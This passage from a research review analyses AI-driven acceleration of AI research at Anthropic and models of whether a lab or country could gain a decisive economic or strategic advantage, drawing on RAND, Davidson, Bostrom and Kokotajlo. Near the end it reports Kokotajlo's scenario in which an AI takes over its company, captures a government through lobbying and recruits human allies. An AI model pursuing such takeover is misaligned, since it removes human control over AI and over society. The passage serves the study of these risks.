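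The main reason to doubt that φ would stay above 1 is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that researchers without it cannot find out which of their ideas work, while computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to express this:

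speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here means how fast the existing staff work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as AI helping as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work, including meetings, in one hour. On the formula used here, if researchers worked ten times as fast with no extra computing power, research would go 3.5 times as fast, and if they worked a hundred times as fast, it would go about 13 times as fast. A shortage of computing power would therefore reduce the gains from faster researchers but never stop them. In a stricter model, where every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, the gains would stop once all the chips were in use.

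The formula also gives a rough estimate of λ. Having ten times as many researchers speeds up research less than having the same researchers work ten times as fast, because some tasks have to follow others. Suppose it is equivalent to having them work 3.2 times as fast, the square root of ten. Then a project with ten times the researchers and ten times the computing power works 5.3 times as fast, which makes λ about 0.73. With the extra researchers alone, it works only 1.9 times as fast. Even if the extra researchers achieved nothing, the extra computing power would make the project 2.8 times as fast.

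The exponents are informed guesses, so 0.73 is only an illustration. But if they are roughly right, a project gains more from concentrating chips than from concentrating people.

### What researchers have measured at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, provides the most detailed evidence so far of AI speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

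The published part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth in the scores had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

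The earlier rate was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress at the frontier had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when METR's comparison period begins. Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if AI does little of the research, so the doubling at Anthropic does not by itself show that AI caused it.

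METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain it. Tadepalli objects that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress without more computing power for experiments, but only twice as fast if that computing power also doubled.

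In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. Suppose that half of past progress came from this and half from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to find better methods, and if that matters as much as their labour, they have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easier discoveries have already been made.

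In July, Kwa had approached the question from the opposite direction, starting with Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if coding had taken half of their time and AI had not helped with the rest, they would be about 2.8 times as productive overall, which would make research about 1.8 times as fast. He thought the true productivity gain was probably a little lower, because AI may write longer code than people do and researchers may now write code they once would not have bothered to write.

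A feedback loop that is already doubling the pace of research could soon accelerate it much further. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion about fully self-improving AI, but allows that bottlenecks could intervene or the estimates could be wrong. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence most relevant to whether a shortage of computing power would slow the loop.

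Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research its AI does, using measures introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's main result, that Claude led 26% of the work. In February the figure had been under 1%. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

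Claude was in effect rating its own importance, so the exact percentage may be biased, though the same bias probably affected the February figure too. The percentage also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still have to finish the slowest ones, the whole project may speed up very little.

These measurements show gains from using AI rather than from concentrating research, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when it had weaker AI. To measure λ, researchers would have to compare laboratories that had equally good AI but different numbers of staff and chips. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, which might suggest that Anthropic was speeding up more than its rivals. But METR offers two possible explanations that are unrelated to the company's size.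 The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

If every laboratory doubled its pace by using AI, the capability gaps between them would also widen twice as fast, but no laboratory would gain months on its rivals. A leader would gain months only if it had better AI than its rivals or more chips to run it on. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added. If Cotra is right, merging the human staff of several laboratories would not have produced that speedup either. Pooling their chips might help more, especially if Tadepalli is right about how much of the acceleration came from computing power.

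Secrecy between developers may affect how much is gained by concentrating research as much as the size of the combined project does. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence would have done so, those developers now have to use researchers and chips to find out what Anthropic already knows.

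## When an economic lead grows by itself

AI that speeds up AI research is only one way a lead can grow by itself. A country that earns more from AI can buy more chips, and a developer whose AI does more work can learn more from how it performs. Either feedback loop might widen the lead even if rivals copied each of the leader's models within months.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to find out when that would happen. The title is Sytsma's term for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance. The term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but refers to income, and a country could have such a lead without being able to dominate anyone by force. It could even have one while only slightly ahead, provided the gap keeps growing.

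### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work a person can. Each bloc could be one country or a group of allies. Sytsma tracks three gaps between the two blocs.

The technology gap, Δx, is the leader's advantage in how much each worker, human or AI, produces. The deployment gap, Δz, is the leader's advantage in adoption, measured as labour per person, counting AI workers. Suppose each AI worker does as much as one person. If the leader runs three AI workers for every person and the follower runs one, the leader has four workers' worth of labour per person and the follower has two. The hardware gap, Δh, is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI.

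Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. When investment in ordinary buildings and machinery keeps up with technology, the gap in income per person is

Δy = Δx + Δz

A leader with technology twice as good and twice the labour per person therefore has four times the income.

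The technology gap changes each year by

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Here φ is a head start, such as a better research staff, that pushes the leader ahead for some months and then fades. λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If rivals copy the leader, λx is negative and the gap shrinks. If better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and this outweighs the copying, λx is positive. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI. A bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

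If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the gap, the gap after t years is its starting size times e^(−0.14t). It halves in about five years (0.693/0.14). Since the gap is a logarithm, a fourfold lead in technology would fall to twofold in five years and to about 1.4-fold in ten.

The equation for deployment is

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

ξ is a temporary head start in adoption, for example because of lighter regulation. ρ describes how far better technology leads to wider use, and λz how quickly the follower's adoption catches up. The term with τ applies only when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. It then pulls deployment back towards what the hardware can support.

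Hardware follows

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

where ψ is a temporary head start in hardware and λh describes how fast the follower closes the gap by building its own. μ is the rate at which the leader turns extra income into extra hardware. Sytsma matches its range to spending of between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The bottom of the range is close to what the world now spends on cloud computing, and the top would be a mobilisation on a wartime scale.

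### When the gap widens

Once the head starts have faded, only the feedback between the gaps can keep the leader ahead. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and hold the technology gap at 1 for a moment. The deployment gap then grows until catch-up in adoption balances the push from better technology, which happens at ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|. The technology gap therefore grows if

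βρ > λxλz

λx and λz are both negative here, so their product is positive. The left side is the strength of the loop from technology to use and back, and the right side is the strength of catching up. A leader can pull away even though rivals copy its technology, provided that it learns from use faster than they copy. If λx is positive, the right side is negative and the lead always grows.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only what its hardware supports, so the deployment gap that matters is Δh and the income gap is Δx + Δh. Extra income now has to pass through new chips and data centres before it teaches the leader anything. With the technology gap at 1 again, the hardware gap settles at μ/|λh + μ|, as long as λh + μ is negative. The lead then grows if

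βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of numbers. In the "scaling wall", leads fade fast and feedback is weak. The "development flywheel" combines fast copying with very strong learning from use. The "stable gap" lies between them, with all three values of λ set to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05.

| Scenario | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
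|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: converges | 0.0005 against 0.06: converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: diverges | 0.01 against 0.015: converges |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: diverges | 0.09 against 0.02: diverges |

In the stable gap, whether the leader pulls away depends on its hardware. With plenty of hardware, a technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of about 2.7, and learning from use then adds 0.53 a year while copying removes 0.15. With scarce hardware, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of only 0.5, so learning adds 0.10 a year, less than copying removes.

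With Sytsma's starting values, deployment outruns hardware almost at once, so the scarce case applies and the lead shrinks. By these equations, the lead eventually takes about 32 years to halve, which is why the gap still looks stable after 20 years. A small increase in μ, from 0.05 to 0.065, would make the lead grow instead.

A hardware shortage therefore protects the follower only while the leader is slow to build more. Once the leader builds faster, the shortage can hurt the follower, which has less income to spend on hardware.

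### Slow investment

The leader also needs factories, vehicles and other ordinary capital to make full use of its AI. In the model, capital accounts for 30% of output. If a leader suddenly became four times as productive but had not yet added capital, its income would be only about 2.6 times the follower's. Its income would rise to four times the follower's as it added capital, but by then the follower might have caught up in technology.

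Slow investment delays divergence but does not prevent it. When hardware is ample, ordinary capital does not appear in the equations for technology and deployment, so the gaps in both keep widening however long factories take to build. When hardware is scarce, capital does affect them, because a leader with less income buys fewer chips. But once capital has caught up, the income gap is the same as it would have been with fast investment, so the threshold for divergence is also the same.

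Slow adoption is a greater risk to a leader than delays in its factories. In the model, a low ρ or a quickly closing deployment gap weakens the loop itself and can turn divergence into convergence.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. Sytsma found no historical evidence for β and ρ, so used values across the whole range from 0 to 1.

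About 21% of the runs converged, 51% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, and the other 28% diverged without reaching that gap in that time. To get that far ahead in 20 years from an equal start, a leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With a hundredfold gap between blocs of equal population, a leader that put 10% of its income into AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's GDP on it every year.

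| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged. In the model's equations, a head start sets the initial gap, and the feedback determines whether it grows. Suppose the gap in log income grows by a factor of e every five years. A leader that starts with a gap of 0.05, or about 5% more income, is 15 times as rich as its rival after 20 years. A leader that starts with a gap of 0.1 is about 235 times as rich. If the feedback is too weak, both leads disappear.

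Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that the technology gap fed its own growth. Another 80 reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. Only two reached it purely because the leader learned from use, since deployment usually grew until hardware limited it.

The self-reinforcing runs also reached a hundredfold gap faster. Sytsma's shorter article on *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years, with some runs taking only three. The median was about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology.

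### Can a follower intervene late?

Sytsma took the extreme runs and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows the growth of its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits where the leader can sell its AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

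The strongest version of denial kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20 in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it. Containment did much worse, at 19% and 1%.

Part of this contrast comes from the size of the policies Sytsma chose to test. The strongest denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24, and the technology gap still grows by itself. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would look much more effective, though it's unclear whether any government could achieve that. The 93% is also based on only about 80 runs.

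Sytsma concludes that weak action early works better than strong action late. The results support acting early against self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early enough. They are less clear for the other runs, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points and strength mattered a great deal. At a fivefold gap, the success rate rose from 30% with weak denial to 93% with strong denial.

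It is also hard to see how the follower would carry out such a policy. The richer country, which has more of the technology to withhold, imposed today's export controls. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's hardware supply only if it controlled something the leader could not easily get elsewhere. Even then, a real follower would probably find the policy harder to carry out as it fell behind, whereas in the model the policy costs nothing and is equally available at every stage.

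### How much the frequencies mean

Half the runs end in a hundredfold gap, but that share is not the probability of such a gap. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-reinforcing by assumption in 62.5% of the draws. The article's statement that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" is hard to accept when most of the runs start with self-reinforcing technology.

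The result depends mostly on the probability of self-reinforcing technology, which the simulations take as given. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, meaning that technology reinforced itself, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who thought self-reinforcing technology had a 10% chance, but accepted the rest of the model, would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

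The upper limit for λx is based on several guesses. Sytsma starts from the recent rate of progress in AI software and assumes that automated research would make it four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of this progress would count towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after imitation. Multiplying these gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

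Evidence about AI laboratories does not settle the value of λx either. AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but λx depends on whether the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Chinese models have persistently lagged behind American ones, perhaps because copying and new discoveries have roughly balanced each other, but we can't infer much from that about what would happen if either changed.

Many of the runs classed as divergent also produced only modest leads. In those that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. The United States has had larger leads over many of its allies without anyone calling them decisive. A 1.3-fold gap might eventually become enormous, but only if the same feedback continued for many more decades.

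That is a strong assumption, because λx, β and the other quantities stay fixed during a run unless Sytsma introduces a policy. In reality, a follower might put more effort into copying as it fell further behind, since it would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this would make some gaps that grow without limit very large but finite instead. The leader might also learn less from each new use of AI once it had seen most kinds of work.

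Constant values can also mislead in the other direction. The head starts in the model fade, but a leader might keep export controls permanently. When hardware is scarce and the gap is stable, a permanent ψ of only 0.02 would keep the leader's income at about four times the follower's in the long run. The model would still count as convergent because the gap would stop growing, but the follower would never catch up.

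### If AI cannot do everything

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a bloc that runs more AI workers always gets proportionately more labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue instead, much as Cowen does, that slow tasks, or weak links, hold back everything else. Suppose a product requires ten equally important tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, doing nine of them infinitely fast would raise output only tenfold.

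Jones and Tonetti estimate how automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and use the result to project the effects of AI. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of these tasks.

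Sytsma considers imperfect substitution in an appendix and concludes that it would not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. At high levels of deployment, the results there come close to those of the main model, but only if AI and human labour are fairly easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity above 1. Below 1, each further increase in AI adds less and less, and the loop from deployment to income weakens as deployment grows. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity is between tasks rather than between people and AI, so the comparison is not exact. Still, weak links would damage the accumulation loop most, because it needs extra AI to produce extra income.

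The model also includes only two blocs, so a follower cannot form an alliance or buy AI from a third country. The two blocs cannot trade with each other either, though trade could raise the follower's income and spread the leader's technology. Sytsma acknowledges these omissions and presents the results as a description of competitive pressures, not a forecast.

### A constant lag in an accelerating economy

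An income gap can widen greatly without any of these loops. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses this comparison to introduce a simpler model, in which poor countries follow the same path as rich ones after a fixed delay. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also examines whether AI could divide countries as the Industrial Revolution did.

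As with AI capabilities, a lead of the same number of years becomes a wider gap when growth speeds up. If two economies both grow at 2% a year and one is ten years ahead, the leader is about 1.2 times as rich as the other. At 18% a year, the same lead makes it more than five times as rich.

Coefficient Giving assumes that rich economies take 15 years to automate fully, that their growth then reaches about 18% a year, and that developing countries outside China follow ten years later. After 25 years, average income in those countries would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The delay occurs because wages there are lower relative to the cost of machines. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle on $65,000, but not one in Malawi on $2,000. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times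 less competitive with labour waits about ten years longer to use them.

If growth at the frontier stays fast and steady, this gap stays at about fivefold. If growth slows again, the followers keep growing quickly for a while and catch up. Being ahead does not lengthen the leader's lead in years in either case. A hundredfold income gap is therefore not enough to show that a country has a decisive economic advantage, because a constant lead in years could produce a gap that large when growth is very fast.

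This is also a case in which slow adoption helps the leader, because the slow adopter is the follower.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson imagines a country that comes to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth might then keep accelerating.

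Davidson illustrates this with a curve on which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, with k at 0.01. They initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger has reached 10 and the smaller about 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. A footnote in the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* converts a lead in output into a lead in time. A country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a 128-fold gap in output.

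Trade changes the calculation because countries that trade can grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

He thinks an American lead in AI could bring the country to that point. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to the rest of the world would give the United States about 73%. The British example is weak evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left its share far below half. Growing eightfold from 1% is also easier than from 25%, because a small country has much more of the world left to overtake. An alliance would need less growth to reach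 that point, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate the work of companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that everyone's output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level, and argues that a country expecting very rapid growth could accept this. Such a country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to negotiate better terms.

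Davidson finds imitation a much more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show a German factory how to build better robots. Engineers in Germany could then study those robots, and the German government could tax them. Selling AI abroad therefore earns the leader money by speeding up adoption, but it also speeds up imitation, which shrinks the lead.

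RAND's model cannot represent this choice because its speed of copying is fixed and wider use always helps the leader. In Davidson's account, the leader can slow the copying, but only by giving up sales. Competing companies would not do that voluntarily, so a government would have to restrict their sales. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

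The members of such an alliance would have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and a single country could rely on its government to stop a region from breaking away.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong that imitation would be a weaker obstacle than Davidson thinks. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed and engineers elsewhere needed three months to take apart and understand a new product, the leader would make 25 years' worth of progress in that time. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. They nearly agreed that the strength of the obstacle depends on how good the follower's AI is. In terms of RAND's model,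 λx would stay strongly negative if both sides had similar AI, and could turn positive if only one side had it.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and started with $1 trillion of factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company would have to double its own every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later judged fast doubling more plausible if the company first used its AI to greatly improve its software.

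Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead. If technology eventually reached its limits, the leader would stop growing and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A high income would not be enough to do this, because other countries would also have to allow it or be unable to stop it.

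CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues more generally that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed. Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason to doubt that wealth alone would be enough. In an exchange Davidson posted under his article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that the American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States still cannot impose its will there. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop the technology to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

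## Whether a short lead in an AI takeoff can be decisive

Even on Davidson's assumptions, a country would need years to outgrow the rest of the world. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a project that developed strongly superintelligent AI only months before anyone else might have time to stop its rivals from developing their own. Stopping them would give it a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent in control of the world.

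Bostrom thinks a short lead is more likely to be decisive if the takeoff is fast. Suppose two projects start their takeoffs six months apart. If each takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival begins. If each lasts ten years and progress is steady, the leader is never ahead by more than a twentieth of the total progress.

Bostrom argues that a slower takeoff might also be enough, because growth could become exponential after "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of his argument, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that before crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader would have to pull away after its own crossover and before its rivals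 reached theirs.

The leader would also have to overcome its small size relative to the rest of the world. One participant in the same discussion suggested that a project might only need to outgrow a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise in productivity would still leave a project smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold rise, which would make a $1 billion budget equivalent to $10 trillion, would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano still agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

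### Thirty years at a hundred times the speed

Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that a lead could be decisive without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. His argument has four premises:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
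2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years gives as much power as 30 years did then.
3. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much, because people and their institutions will change more slowly than the technology.
4. The pressure to earn money quickly will not rise as much either, so a leader can live on investors' money for several years without selling its discoveries.

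He concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

For the first premise, Kokotajlo uses Elo, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. But Germany in 1939 had thousands of tanks and aircraft, people trained to use them and factories to replace them, while a laboratory 30 years ahead in knowledge would have none of these. The comparison shows what a 30-year lead in technology already in use might be worth, and a lead in invention alone could be worth much less.

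The leader builds up its lead by hoarding, which means keeping its own discoveries private while using everyone else's public ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 private ones and each of ten rivals has 50. The rivals have found far more private ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more ideas find new ones faster, the leader's advantage will grow. The leader can therefore stay ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined.

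Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad and failed. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks much more than one company, and that spies and entrepreneurs had decades to get the technology out. He also points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

The fourth premise is harder to defend, because a company that hoards its AI gives up income it could spend on research. According to Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, this tradeoff would disappear if improving its own AI always earned a project more than any other investment, because the most profitable strategy would then also improve its AI fastest. Otherwise, the leader might do better to rent out its AI while keeping its methods secret, as companies do today. A rival with enough money could then rent the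 best AI available and use it to build its own.

Rivals could also form a coalition and share research that the leader could not use. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which could gain the decisive advantage.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts one year ahead and its lead narrows to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

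### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later explains a more serious mistake: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Hoarding increases the lead in ideas, but the premise about 0.3 to 3 years requires a lead in time, which can shrink even as the lead in ideas grows.

Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead in a field that adds 100 ideas a year, which gives it a clock-time lead of one year. Now suppose the field speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader widens its margin to 150 ideas by hoarding. Its capability lead has grown by 50%, but its clock-time lead has shrunk to about eight weeks, because a rival moving at the new pace can cover 150 ideas in that time.

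If every project keeps all its advances to itself, the leader's head start, measured in time, stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the leader gets 90% of its acceleration from the wind, the distance grows only slightly, and the time between the cars shrinks sharply.

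His model can be used to estimate how much. Suppose that both projects find ideas in proportion to those they already know, that they are equally good at it, and that the field's speed grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. If the leader finds a constant share s of its new ideas itself and the field becomes S times faster, the lead in ideas grows by a factor of S^s. The lead in time is multiplied by S^(s − 1). A leader that starts 100 ideas and one year ahead ends up with these leads:

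| Share of its new ideas the leader finds itself | Field ten times faster | Field a hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 ideas, or 7 weeks | 158 ideas, or 6 days |
| 30% | 200 ideas, or 10 weeks | 400 ideas, or 2 weeks |
| 100% | 1,000 ideas, or 1 year | 10,000 ideas, or 1 year |

A commenter on Kokotajlo's correction asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that this might well be a better model. His second premise already implies it, because it makes a lead of 3,000 ideas decisive at any speed, whether that lead is 30 years at 100 ideas a year, three years at 1,000 a year, or 0.3 years at 10,000 a year.

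On that view, the leader in the example has gone from 100 ideas to 150 but is still only a twentieth of the way to a decisive lead. In the table, only the leader that relies entirely on its own discoveries passes 3,000, once the field is 30 times faster. But the threshold comes from a rough guess about history. If 200 ideas in one important area, such as hacking, were enough, a leader that found only 30% of its new ideas itself could gain a decisive lead.

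Clock time would still matter, because a large capability lead that lasts eight weeks is useful only if the leader can turn it into power before it ends. If a country's factories can double their output in a year, they can increase it by only about 11% in eight weeks.

A leader that is also better at research than its rivals would do better than the table suggests. Kokotajlo thinks a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically important research when takeoff began. Suppose the company hides its 30%, everything else is public, and a rival relies entirely on public research. The rival will eventually know 70% as many ideas as the leader. If the stock of ideas doubles every year, the rival will be about six months behind. This is a real lead, but the model does not show that it would be decisive.

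Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. But he did not expect a company to be able to do the same. In the earlier discussion that Grace hosted, he had argued that a government was more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than the company was to seize the world's assets.

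Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company that might take over the American government through lobbying and activism, with its AI's help, rather than fight it. He thought the AI might already have taken over the company. Participants in Grace's discussion had offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as a precedent, since a few hundred men had defeated empires of millions. Others pointed out that the Spanish had many local allies and that European diseases killed huge numbers of people. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human allies too. Human allies would make a small actor more dangerous, but its success would then depend on much more than its lead in technology.

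### How long could the leader stop?

A lead in time can mean two things. A follower may be where the leader was six months ago but need a year to catch up even if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calls the first figure the calendar lag and the second the catch-up time. Current estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones measure the calendar lag. Nobody has observed the catch-up time, because the leading developers have never stopped.

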